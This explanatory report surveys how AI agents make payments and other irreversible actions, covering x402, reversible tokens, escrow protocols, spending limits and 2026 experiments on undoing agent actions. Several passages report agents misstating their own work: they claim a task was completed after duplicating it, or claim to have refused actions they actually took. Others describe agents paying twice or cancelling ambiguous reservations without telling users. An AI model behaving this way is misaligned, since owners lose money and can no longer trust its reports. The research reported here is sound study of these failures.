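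Sellers have a good reason to insist on payment first. In more than 25,000 test requests, Li and colleagues found that a server that delivers before the payment is final can go unpaid up to 5.18% of the time, even with an honest facilitator. They also produced the opposite failure, where the buyer's money moved but the server still refused the request. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked x402 and three similar protocols with software that searches for sequences of messages that break a stated rule. They identified 40 previously undocumented problems and concluded that individually valid steps can still produce a payment that doesn't match the user's authorisation or the service.

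A failure can also lead the agent to pay twice. Coinbase warns that a payment may still be pending when the server stops waiting for it. If the agent then signs a new payment, the seller may receive both. Resending the original signed payment avoids this because the money moves only once.

An agent can also make a bad purchase without any of these failures. If it requests the forecast for the wrong Portland, every step works and the seller owes nothing. The forecast costs one cent, so the sensible response is to buy the right one as well. The lack of refunds matters more when an agent pays for a $230 hotel room the same way.

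### Tokens that judges can take back

Most Ethereum tokens, including USDC, follow the ERC-20 standard. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (Wang, Wang and Boneh, 2022) proposes a version in which each payment stays reversible for a short period, such as four days.

Each account has a reversible and a non-reversible balance. Incoming tokens go into the reversible balance and move to the non-reversible one after four days. The holder can spend from either balance, but every payment starts a new four-day period for the recipient. A business that spends its income every day would have almost nothing in its non-reversible balance.

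To dispute a payment, the sender submits evidence and a deposit. A panel of judges, drawn at random from a large pool, decides within a day or two whether to freeze the tokens. After a trial that may take weeks or months, the judges either return the frozen tokens to the sender or release them.

The recipient may have spent some of the money before the freeze. Suppose an agent sends 200 tokens to a stranger by mistake. The stranger pays 50 to a café and then 70 to a friend, who gives 30 to a roommate. None of them had any other reversible tokens. The contract first freezes the 80 tokens the stranger still has, which leaves 120 to find. It then goes through the stranger's payments from newest to oldest, which makes the friend responsible for 70 and the café for 50. The friend has only 40 left, so the roommate becomes responsible for the other 30.

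| Account | Received | Passed on | Still there | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 200 | 120 | 80 | 80 |
| Café | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Friend | 70 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Roommate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

If the stranger had started with 100 reversible tokens, 180 would remain, and the contract would freeze all of them. The friend, as the most recent recipient, would be responsible for the missing 20, and the café and the roommate would keep their money. Wang and colleagues chose this order because dividing responsibility evenly can leave part of the payment unfrozen. They prove that their method freezes exactly the disputed amount if there are no earlier freezes and nobody has destroyed any tokens, for instance by redeeming them for dollars.

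Like Arbitrum's override, the method would work for tokens sent to an address that no one holds a key to. The paper's example is Juno, a blockchain whose users voted in 2022 to send $36 million to an address that turned out to be mistyped.

For other mistakes, the four days are a serious limit. The contract checks the payment's age when the judges order the freeze, so if they take two days to decide, the owner has only two days to notice the mistake. The designer who asks after two weeks where the $200 is would be too late. The proposal also mainly targets theft, and the sender has to show that the transfer was unauthorised. If the agent had permission to pay, its owner would need a record of the original instruction to convince the judges to accept a broader rule.

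### What reversible money costs sellers

In the example, the café has lost 50 tokens although it served its customer honestly. It can protect itself by accepting only tokens from the non-reversible balance, or by charging more when customers pay with reversible ones. Wang and colleagues expect some exchanges to charge more in this way. Even if a seller accepts only non-reversible tokens, the buyer can still dispute the payment for four days.

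At an interest rate of 5% a year, waiting four days for $200 costs a seller about 11 cents, so a reasonable discount would be about that size. The hypothetical business from earlier, whose agent gets 0.1% of its payments wrong, gained 15 cents per payment when the recovery fraction rose from 0.05 to 0.8. If sellers passed on the cost of waiting, the business would keep only four cents of that gain, before paying for any disputes. At an error rate of 1%, the gain is $1.50, which is much larger than the 11-cent cost. Reversible tokens therefore make most sense for agents that often make mistakes or for payments that are especially likely to be wrong.

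Wang and colleagues reply that neither side has to wait when both sides of a trade are reversible. If someone swaps one reversible token for another and the first payment is undone, the other party can ask for its own tokens back. They expect more tokens to become reversible as a result. The café would still have to wait, because it can't take back a coffee it has served.

The judges may also decide wrongly or take bribes. The proposal makes bribery harder by keeping a panel's members secret until all have voted and paying them the same however they vote. If the judges refuse a freeze, the contract destroys the rest of the sender's deposit, so nobody profits from the refusal. The contract also prevents even corrupt judges from reversing payments that are too old. These are sensible precautions against dishonesty, but they don't help an honest panel work out what an owner meant by an ambiguous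 instruction.

Panels are also expensive for small payments. The paper's example is a panel of 12. If each member spent ten minutes on a $200 dispute at $60 an hour, the panel would cost $120. A single arbitrator whom both sides accept in advance would be cheaper. A September 2026 draft on disputes between agents, published through the IETF (2026), takes this approach. Under the draft, the pool of arbitrators is named when the owner deploys the agent, and a filing fee discourages weak claims. Silence counts as approval, which keeps costs down but works against an owner who reads the statements every three months.

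### Holding the money until the seller delivers

Escrow avoids the problem of tracing spent money because the seller isn't paid until a condition is met. The difficulties are deciding who confirms delivery and coordinating the payment with the seller's own deadlines.

*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) addresses both problems. Suppose an agent is booking a $230 hotel room, which the hotel will reserve until 12:30 without payment. Software connected to the hotel's booking system obtains the reservation, and the agent receives a signed offer that fixes the price, the deadlines and the refund rules. The agent signs a payment for that exact offer, and an escrow contract takes the $230. If the hotel confirms the room, the company that runs the system (the operator) submits a signed receipt and the contract pays the hotel. If the hotel can't confirm the room,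 the operator returns the money. If the operator does nothing, the buyer can reclaim the money after the escrow expires.

The danger is that the hotel confirms the room just as the buyer reclaims the money. The protocol therefore requires

confirmation deadline + margin < escrow expiry ≤ reservation expiry − clock error

The margin covers the time it takes the operator to submit the payment and the blockchain to finalise it. With a margin of five minutes and a clock error of 30 seconds, the escrow could expire at 12:29 and the hotel would have to confirm by 12:23. If the operator is late anyway, the buyer gets the money back and the operator owes the hotel $230.

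For most orders, appointments and trips, the receipt proves only that the connecting software reported a confirmation, so a hotel booking could have a valid receipt even if the room doesn't exist. The buyer can challenge the receipt within a set period, such as 24 hours. The suggested period is 72 hours when the only evidence is the seller's statement. For work whose quality is a matter of opinion, the contract waits for the buyer's approval or an arbitrator's ruling. Mohammadkhani and colleagues have so far published a specification and a test plan, but no measurements from a deployed system.

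x402r adds escrow, refund periods and an arbitrator to x402 itself. The code that A1igator (2026), in *authCapture TS sdk*, submitted to the x402 project gives one address the power to release, cancel or refund a payment. The merchant chooses this address. It can belong to the facilitator or to a contract that follows an arbitrator's decisions, so a buyer should find out which before paying. If nobody releases the money in time, the buyer can reclaim it. An example server in the first version allowed 30 days for releasing the money and 60 days for refunds, both counted from the start.

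The developers ran the code on a public test network, where all four integration tests and all eight combinations of server and payment method they tried succeeded. This testing had also exposed two bugs that earlier simulated tests had missed, one of which made every payment of a certain type fail. Both bugs blocked payments rather than losing money, but they show why an escrow contract needs to be tested against the real contracts it depends on.

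Circle's *Refund Protocol* is a similar escrow contract for stablecoins. It has a lockup period and an arbitrator, and the seller can withdraw funds early if the parties have agreed to it.

### Paying only for a result

A402 removes the decision about delivery from people, at least for computing services. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A402*, have the seller run the service inside a protected part of a processor, which can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The buyer's side first locks money in a payment channel, an arrangement that lets two parties make many payments and record only the opening and closing balances on the blockchain. Each purchase then has four steps:

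1. The buyer's side sends the request and reserves the price.
2. The protected program produces the result, encrypts it with a secret number *t*, and returns it with an incomplete signature that only *t* can complete.
3. The buyer's side checks the incomplete signature and signs a conditional payment.
4. The seller reveals *t* to collect the money, and the buyer's side uses *t* to decrypt the result.

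A seller who refuses to reveal *t* directly can still collect the payment through the blockchain, but doing so publishes the completed signature. The buyer's side can then calculate *t* by comparing the completed signature with the incomplete one. As long as the protected hardware is secure, the seller therefore can't take the money and withhold the result.

In the prototype's tests, 100 simulated clients sent 100 to 10,000 requests through a single large server. Each request included 200 milliseconds of artificial work and a 10-millisecond delay for each network connection. Requests took 0.34 to 0.37 seconds on average, and throughput peaked at 2,875 requests per second. Opening and closing a channel cost $3.35 on a test version of Ethereum, assuming typical prices, while 100 separate x402 payments cost $95.02.

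The saving looks much smaller on the networks agents actually use. The comparison assumes that every x402 payment is made on Ethereum's main network, but Coinbase's facilitator uses cheaper networks and charges $0.001 per payment after a free monthly allowance. At that price, 100 payments cost ten cents, and a $3.35 channel would pay for itself only after 3,350 requests, though a channel on a cheaper network would also cost less. Coinbase also aims to settle 95% of payments on Base, the network in the weather example, within 0.9 seconds, so the gain in speed is modest. A402's protection against paying for nothing is a better reason to use it.

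| | Agentic Settlement Protocol | x402r | A402 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller never delivers | Money returns, unless the operator accepts a false receipt | Money returns, unless the merchant's chosen address releases it | Seller isn't paid |
| Seller delivers poor work | Challenge or arbitration | Arbitration, if the merchant has set it up | No remedy if the approved program ran correctly |
| Agent orders the wrong thing | Refund under the seller's rules | Refund if the chosen address agrees | No remedy |
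| Agent repeats the order with a new signature | Pays again | Pays again | Pays again |
| Waiting time | Until the seller confirms, then usually a challenge period | Up to 30 days in the example | Under 0.4 seconds in tests |
| Cost | 1.5% in the paper's example | Network fees, plus any fee the merchant sets | $3.35 per channel in tests |

The signed offer in the Agentic Settlement Protocol adds some protection against payments to the wrong address. An agent can't send the designer's $200 to another contractor by copying an old address, because the escrow would accept the money only for an offer made on the other contractor's behalf. But the hotel in Portland, Oregon, would make a valid offer, confirm the room and receive the $230. The protocol would then refund only what the hotel's rules allow, which is nothing for a non-refundable room.

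An owner can have the agent buy refundable goods where possible. Suppose a refundable room costs $250 instead of $230, and the owner would always notice a mistake in time to cancel. The extra $20 is worth paying only if the chance of a mistake is above about 9%. If the agent errs once in 1,000 bookings, the owner would do much better to choose the $230 room and have the agent show them the name of the state before it pays.

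### Limits and checks before the wallet signs

Controls applied before a payment is signed can block or limit an agent's own mistakes, and they work the same way whether or not the payment is final. Coinbase's x402 software lets an owner limit each payment and the total over a period, and restrict the agent to certain networks, tokens and recipients. The software reserves part of the limit before each payment. If it can't determine whether the payment went through, it keeps the reservation, so the agent may spend less than its limit but not more. These controls exist only in the TypeScript version, so an owner whose agent uses Python has to build them separately.

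Three examples show which mistakes refunds, delays and limits can catch. An owner has $5,000 in a wallet and wants an AI agent to pay a designer $200 when a logo is finished. In the first example, the agent sends the designer $2,000. In the second, it sends $200 to the wrong contractor. In the third, it mistakes a draft for the finished logo and pays the designer $200 too early.

| Control | $2,000 instead of $200 | Wrong contractor | Payment for a draft |
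|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of $500 per payment | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it |
| List of approved recipients | Misses it | Stops it only if the contractor isn't listed | Misses it |
| Fresh balance check | Misses it, because the wallet has enough | Misses it | Misses it |
| Simulation | Shows $2,000 leaving, but doesn't object | Shows the address, but doesn't object | Misses it |
| 24-hour delay | Stops it if the owner looks | Stops it if the owner recognises the error | Stops it if the owner knows the logo isn't finished |
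| Second signature | Stops it if the signer compares the invoice | Stops it if the signer checks the payee | Stops it if the signer knows the logo isn't finished |

A payment limit is the simplest of these designs and the hardest for the agent to misunderstand, but it has to be close to the usual amount. With a limit of $500, the agent could still send $450 instead of $200. A daily limit of, say, $1,000 also stops a loop of small payments. A list of approved recipients is less useful because the owner knows the contractor in the example and has probably approved that address already. The wallet would also have to match each approved address to a particular invoice.

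Checking the wallet's current balance before paying would probably have prevented Lobstar Wilde's mistake. This check catches mistakes about what the wallet contains, but not about whom to pay.

Simulation runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current state and reports what would happen. It reliably catches payments that would fail. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive* illustrates the limits of simulation with an agent that sends USDC to the right address on the wrong blockchain, where the recipient can't use it. The amount is normal, the address is on the approved list and the simulation succeeds because the transfer works. The article recommends sending a tiny test payment first and continuing only after the recipient has confirmed it through a separate, trusted channel. This would catch the wrong blockchain and probably the wrong contractor, but not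 the wrong amount or payment for the unfinished logo. The article warns that a test that passes when the real payment would fail is worse than no test.

Delays have a long history in cryptocurrency. Wang and colleagues describe Reversecoin, a 2015 project that gave each account a second key, kept offline, which could cancel a payment during a waiting period or confirm it at once. A later proposal for Bitcoin gives the owner of a vault 24 hours to cancel a withdrawal. Wang and colleagues object that a thief might steal the second key or trick the owner into using it, but this is less of a concern when the agent has made a mistake. A larger problem is that many agent payments must go through quickly. In the Agentic Settlement Protocol's sample offer, the agent has 15 minutes to pay, so a 24-hour delay would make the purchase impossible. Delays are much better suited to invoices and large transfers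 than to purchases of weather data.

A wallet can delay only part of a payment. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (See and Tan, 2026) demonstrates a system that checks payments against financial regulations. If a payment is too large to approve without more evidence, the system sends part of it immediately and holds the rest in escrow until the buyer supplies the evidence. An owner could adapt this to unusual amounts. If the agent tried to send $2,000, the designer would receive $200 and the other $1,800 would stay in escrow pending an explanation. If the agent paid the wrong contractor, the first $200 would still be lost. The paper shows two scenarios and reports no measurements of speed or cost.

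A second signature can come from a person or another program, and it adds protection only if the second signer uses different information. If an agent makes a mistake in one payment out of 1,000 and an independent checker catches 90% of those mistakes, one mistaken payment in 10,000 gets through. But if the checker takes the designer's address from the same outdated message the agent used, it will approve the mistaken payment every time. A checker that reads the invoice directly is more useful than a second copy of the agent with the same files.

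### Approvals that nobody reads

The designs in the last two rows of the table depend on someone checking the payments carefully, and reviewers may stop reading after hundreds of correct ones. As with ChatGPT Wallet, approving a mistaken payment without reading it also weakens any later claim for a refund.

The best solution is to ask for approval less often. If an agent makes 10,000 payments and each check takes 30 seconds, checking all of them takes 83 hours. If only 2% go to new recipients, checking just those takes 100 minutes. These are also the payments where, by the earlier calculation, a review is worth its cost even for quite small amounts. A total spending limit can cap losses on the rest.

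The content of the request also matters. An owner who sees 40 characters of an address is unlikely to spot the wrong contractor. "Pay Northside Plumbing $200 for a logo" makes the mistake obvious, provided the wallet takes the name from its own list of recipients and the purpose from the invoice. If the agent writes the description, it will probably repeat its mistake and name the designer as the recipient.

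Owners can also measure how carefully they or their staff review payments. The wallet could occasionally show the reviewer a deliberately wrong payment, which it would never send, and record whether the reviewer rejects it. If reviewers catch only 30% of these, the owner should lower the agent's spending limit instead of adding more approvals.

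## Experiments on agents whose actions can and cannot be undone

An owner who wants to require delays or approvals for some of an agent's actions must decide which ones. One way is to sort actions by whether anyone can undo them, and several research groups tested this in 2026. Most of their experiments involved files, bookings and customer records rather than money, but they are relevant to payments because they show how agents behave when a mistake is easy to fix and when it isn't.

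### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study what happens when a user changes their mind while an agent is in the middle of a task. They sort the agent's actions into four classes:

- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent. (Engineers usually use the word more broadly, for any action that has the same effect however often somebody repeats it.)
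- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. An agent that has created a file can delete it.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. Cancelling a ticket for a fee is an example.
- Irreversible actions have no remedy, or none at a reasonable cost. The examples include a settled financial transaction.

The paper then proves that if a new request conflicts with something the agent has already done, the cost of fixing it is zero for an idempotent action, usually small for a reversible one, and always above zero for a compensable one. If the action was irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new request, however well it plans.

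The proof takes one sentence per class because each case restates a definition. For example, compensable actions always cost something to fix because Zhai and colleagues define them that way. Deciding which class a real action belongs to is harder. The misdirected $200 payment is compensable if the contractor returns it and irreversible if a stranger keeps it, and an agent with the wrong address can't predict which will happen.

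A corollary goes further and is wrong as stated. Let ρ be the share of the agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. Zhai and colleagues conclude that among *n* actions, the expected number with an unavoidable cost is at least

(1 − ρ)*n*

But ρ is based on the tools available to an agent, and the cost depends on how often the agent uses each one. An agent with nine search tools and one payment tool has a ρ of 0.9, so the corollary predicts at least 100 costly actions in 1,000. Over those 1,000 actions, the agent might make any number of payments, including none. Even a compensable action costs nothing to fix if the new request doesn't conflict with it.

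StreamBench, the benchmark in the same paper, is a counterexample to the corollary. Its tasks have 12 to 15 steps, and the first eight are always idempotent or reversible. When ρ is 0.25, the corollary predicts at least six costly actions in those eight steps, but there are none. It predicts more than 11 over a 15-step task, but they could occur only in the last seven steps.

### Undoing part of a task

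In StreamBench, an agent uses simulated tools to plan an event, arrange travel or publish a report. Just after the agent takes its first compensable action, the user makes a request that contradicts it. For example, the user asks for an outdoor barbecue after the agent has sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner.

Zhai and colleagues propose a partial rollback. When a new request arrives, the agent checks its compensable and irreversible actions in order until it finds one that conflicts with the request. It keeps everything before that action, undoes or compensates for everything from it onward, and makes a new plan. The researchers compared this with other responses in 1,008 runs of the language model DeepSeek-V3, 144 for each response. A second copy of the model graded the results from 1 to 5.

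| Response to the new request | Quality | Steps discarded | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew the request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Partial rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the request | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

A full restart discarded 14.6 times as many steps as partial rollback, and the difference in quality was small enough to be chance. Partial rollback used 17% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes), so it didn't save computing. The quality result didn't hold for a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with which partial rollback scored 2.07, a full restart 2.48, and ignoring the user 2.08.

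The rule can also undo too much. If an agent pays the wrong contractor and then books the right hotel, the rule cancels the booking too, perhaps for a fee, because it came later. Zhai and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal, but only among methods that pick one point in the task and discard everything after it. When payments are unrelated, correcting only the mistaken one costs less.

The main runs provide little evidence about final payments, because each change of mind was designed to contradict a compensable action, and in the event and travel tasks the payments came last. In a separate set of runs, a simple script replaced the language model, and the change of mind came after all the compensable and irreversible actions. All the methods then scored between 2.89 and 3.11, so undoing actions no longer helped much. The researchers also decide whether a cancellation works in a simulation.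 They can measure how much work a rollback rule preserves when a cancellation succeeds, but not whether a real hotel or contractor would accept one.

### Labels for 536 real tools

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classify 536 tools that agents already use. The tools come from 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software.

| Class | Meaning | Tools | Share |
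|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1 | Agent or owner can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 | 5.8% |
| R2 | A further action compensates at a known, limited cost | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3 | Recovery needs another person or open-ended effort | 39 | 7.3% |
| R4 | Irreversible, including anything shown to outsiders | 115 | 21.5% |

An action qualifies as R1 only if someone has a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its owner can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A blockchain payment to another person fails the last two conditions.

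The 21.5% is a share of tools, so it has the same weakness as ρ in that it doesn't account for how often an agent uses each tool. An agent could call only R0 tools, or it could call a single R4 tool a thousand times.

The labels are also drafts, which Waghmare and Sufi wrote with the help of AI. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, but only 75 of the ratings matched the draft. Most of the others put the tool in a higher, less recoverable class. For 139 of the ratings, Sufi approved an AI's suggestions in batches, so the check wasn't independent. Sufi left two tools from the payment company Stripe unrated, one that sets up a recipient and one that converts currency, because he didn't have enough evidence about how they work.

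Most of the disagreement was about the middle classes. The ratings matched 58 of 68 labels in R0 and R4, but only 17 of 80 in the three classes between them. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so it overstates the disagreement for a typical tool. If the match rates in each class held for the whole list, about 74% of labels would match. But the labels matter most in the middle classes, since an owner can tell that reading a file is harmless without a classification system. Draft labels like these are useful for finding out what people disagree about, such as whether notifying an outsider makes a change irreversible, but they don't measure how often agents do irreversible things.

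### Why approval requests did not fall

An agent that asks for approval only when an action is hard to undo should interrupt its owner less often. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counting the approval requests that different rules would have triggered. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, a simple rule requiring approval before any change would have triggered 1,895 requests, while their rule based on how hard actions are to undo would have triggered 1,904.

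This is partly because the rule also requires approval before an agent that has read data sends anything to an unapproved destination, in case of a leak. But the classes exempt few actions anyway, since by default the rule skips approval only for R0 and R1, and few tools that change something are in R1. Saving a copy of a file before each edit can turn some edits into R1 actions, but this removed only one approval request from the runs without an attack.

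The additional rule about leaks helped against attacks. Waghmare and Sufi could identify the harmful action in 29 attacked runs. Their rule would have triggered a question about that action in all 29, and the simple rule in 18. The 11 extra cases all depended on treating visiting a web page as a possible leak, which has little to do with an agent's honest mistakes.

A replay can count requests accurately, but it can't show what would have happened next. If the owner had refused one action, the agent might have tried another, but the recording continues unchanged. The replay also can't show whether the owner would have read any of the 1,904 requests.

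### How an undo can erase later work

Even a correct R1 label doesn't make an undo safe. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edits a file and someone else then edits a different paragraph. Restoring the copy from before the agent's edit removes the mistake but also deletes the other person's work. This happened with all four versions of the file they tried.

The database test had the same result. The agent created a table by mistake, and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but also erased the new row. A check that only compared the database with its earlier state would have reported success.

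In a third test, the agent saved a change in Git, software that records successive versions of a project, and a colleague then saved another. A command meant to undo the agent's change instead removed the colleague's change from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

The same thing can happen with money. Suppose an account holds $1,000, an agent wrongly pays out $200, and a customer then pays in $300, which brings the balance to $1,100. Restoring the old balance of $1,000 would erase the customer's payment. A separate entry that returns the $200 gives the correct balance of $1,300. Banks correct mistakes with entries like this, and the DAO fork worked similarly.

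Files can also be restored more safely with a three-way merge, which compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's edit. This worked when the agent's edit and the later one were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. Waghmare and Sufi chose these small tests to expose particular problems, so the results show that an exact restoration can destroy work but not how often it does.

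### Refusing actions with a low score

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace classes with a score and block any action that scores too low. For each tool, an expert writes down how to undo it and gives a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for their confidence in that answer. Each step of the undo then gets a score:

- If an exact inverse exists, the score is *w*.
- If the undo works only under some condition, the score is *w* while the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
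- If compensation is possible, the score is *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss is a number between 0 and 1 that the expert assigns to what remains, such as a fee.
- If the action uses something up for good or has an effect outside the system, the score is 0.

An undo's score is the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. Suppose an expert is 0.9 confident that an agent can change a flight back, with a loss of 0.05. The score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.855, so POLAR allows the change. With a loss of 0.2, the score is 0.72 and POLAR blocks it.

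The score resembles the recovery fraction, but it also falls when the expert is unsure. It doesn't account for how likely a mistake is or how much money is at stake. If an expert marked blockchain payments as irreversible, a one-cent purchase of weather data and a $450,000 transfer would both score 0. An agent whose job is to make payments couldn't work under such a rule.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They ran six models in each setting, and POLAR raised the average score in eight of the 18 combinations. The gains were largest for the four weaker models in the airline tasks, where Qwen3-8B, for example, rose from 0.351 to 0.462. Stronger models often did worse with POLAR. In the shop tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213, probably because POLAR blocked customers' legitimate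 requests for returns and exchanges.

Even the airline gains may come from stopping a weak agent from making changes, rather than from judging which changes can be undone. Kang and colleagues also ran a version that counted an action as reversible only if another tool could exactly undo it. No airline tool has such an inverse, so this version blocked nearly every change. It raised Qwen3-8B's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests.

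These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, and nobody labelled POLAR's 1,745 blocked actions as harmful or harmless. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that *τ-bench* (the predecessor of τ²-bench) and similar benchmarks count a payment or deletion as correct if it completes the task, even if the information behind it later turns out to be wrong and nobody can trace the action to repair it.

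### Whether agents take more care with final actions

The earlier formula for expected loss treats the error rate and the recovery fraction as independent. They would be linked if agents were more careful with actions they can't undo than with actions they can.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, examined whether agents were more careful with irreversible actions in 25,930 simulated episodes in which they sent emails, charged customers and launched software. The simulator made some requests fail in ambiguous ways, such as a timeout that left the agent unable to tell whether its request had gone through. After such failures, agents repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6% of episodes and reversible ones in 6.3%. The difference could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that agents were more careful when a mistake couldn't be undone.

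Checking whether an action had gone through before retrying it didn't always prevent duplicates. The strongest models duplicated only 0.5% of actions that had gone through before the timeout, because they checked first. When the first request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing and duplicated the action 56% of the time. The best remedy was an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. Offering a key for every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. Resending the original signed payment in x402 works much the same way.

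In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes more misleading reports, in which agents claim to have refused an irreversible action that they had taken. An owner who relies on such reports may miss the deadline for a refund.

There is some evidence that being able to undo an action makes agents less careful. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations matched that name. They also tested 13 older agents in a version where the tool's description said the action was reversible and the agent had a tool for restoring the record. Agents that had previously held back now acted more often. Of the 12 that went ahead when the search reported a second match, 11 told the user about the doubt in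 at most half of those runs, so users may often not have known that there was anything to undo.

The two results are compatible, because Zhao and colleagues told the agents that they could undo the action, while Li's agents mostly had to work out whether they could. If the effect also occurs with payments, it narrows the gap in expected losses between reversible and final systems. If the agent in the invented business made twice as many mistakes when it knew it could reverse them, its expected loss from reversible payments would rise from $400 to $800, and the factor of 4.75 would fall to about 2.4. Zhao and colleagues didn't run this version of the test with the newest models, which were much more cautious in the other tests whenever a search reported a second match.

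### What live payments add

One of these experiments used real money. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) had 12 models buy data with USDC through x402 on the Solana blockchain. Each model did 80 payment tasks with tiny budgets, such as 2.4 cents. The researchers compared every settled payment with the seller's quote and the agent's expense report.

Of the 960 runs, 119 (12%) contained a payment or budget error. About a third of the tasks were designed to test agents against dishonest sellers or other traps, so this rate is not a reliable estimate for ordinary use. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Three models made no payment or budget errors, but a model with a true error rate of almost 4% could also complete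 80 tasks without one.

The live test measures errors well because the payments leave a record that the agent can't misreport. It doesn't measure whether mistaken payments can be recovered. The sellers were simulated and shared one wallet, so nobody had to persuade an independent recipient to return a payment. All the payments were final, so the test also had no comparison group with reversible payments.

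A better experiment would randomly assign the same tasks to final payments or to payments with a refund period, for example through escrow. It would separately vary what the agents are told, so that some are told a refundable payment is final and others that a final payment is refundable. Comparing agents by what they were told would show whether being told a payment is final changes how often they err, and comparing the payment types would show how much money is recovered.

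The sample size needed depends on how often agents err. Researchers would need about 1,050 independent payments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between Li's rates of 9.6% and 6.3%. For error rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, they would need about 23,500 per group. Using one-cent payments would keep the total to $235 per group, but few people would try to recover such a small amount.

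Researchers could separately measure the recovery fraction, the share of misdirected money that is returned, by deliberately sending payments to the wrong people. A hundred misdirected payments of $200 would put at most $20,000 at risk and wouldn't require waiting for agents to make 100 mistakes. The recipients would have to agree beforehand to take part in a study of payments, without being told which payments were wrong. People who know researchers are watching are probably more likely to return money, so the result would be closer to an upper limit on the recovery fraction than to an average.

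## Giving agents authority over other irreversible actions

Payments are a small part of what AI agents do, and most of their other actions are easier to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, and judged 0.8% of them irreversible.

### How Anthropic counted irreversible actions

The sample came from the public interface that other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's Claude models. Claude classified each call separately, using the instructions and conversation that came before it. The study's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer. Claude also judged that 80% of calls came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a human involved in some way.

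The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic's staff checked the classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. Human involvement also doesn't mean that anybody approved the call.

The 0.8% figure could be too high or too low, because Claude couldn't see the customer's backups or refund arrangements. Some of the actions may also have been simulated. One group of agents traded cryptocurrency with little human direction, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

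The 0.8% figure is also a share of calls rather than jobs. An agent that edits files 500 times and then emails one customer adds 500 reversible calls and one irreversible call to the count. Software engineering, which involves many such edits, made up almost half the sample. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a job with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so the share of jobs with an irreversible call is likely to be lower than 55% but still well above 0.8%.

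A small number of irreversible actions can cause much of the expected harm from an agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, eight of them irreversible, and each action is equally likely to be wrong. A mistake costs $1 if the action is reversible and $200 if it isn't. The eight irreversible actions then account for 62% of the expected harm.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the software company Dayos uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which includes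 security changes, because mistakes there are severe and hard to reverse.

### Payments compared with other actions

An owner deciding whether to trust an agent with an irreversible action needs to know whether anyone can remedy any harm, whether a limit can cap it in advance, whether someone will notice it in time, and whether an insurer would cover it. The answers below are rough and vary from case to case.

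| Action | Making good the harm | Capping it in advance | Noticing in time | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final payment | The same amount of money | A spending limit or a small balance | Often too late to stop it | Possible up to a fixed sum |
| Deleting data | A backup, if one exists | Backups the agent can't reach | Usually when somebody needs the data | Partial |
| Sending a message or a secret | Sometimes an apology or money | Limits on what the agent can read and whom it can contact | Often only if the recipient complains | Partial |
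| Driving | Money for damage, but not for a death | Limits on speed and area | A crash is obvious, but only afterwards | Well established |
| Medical treatment | Sometimes further treatment | Limits on doses and drugs | Often late, because illness can hide the error | Established for clinicians |
| Using a weapon | Nothing restores a life | Limits on area and targets | Sometimes never | Ordinary policies generally exclude war |

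Money is the easiest of these to deal with. A mistaken payment of $200 costs its owner $200, and another $200 fully replaces it.

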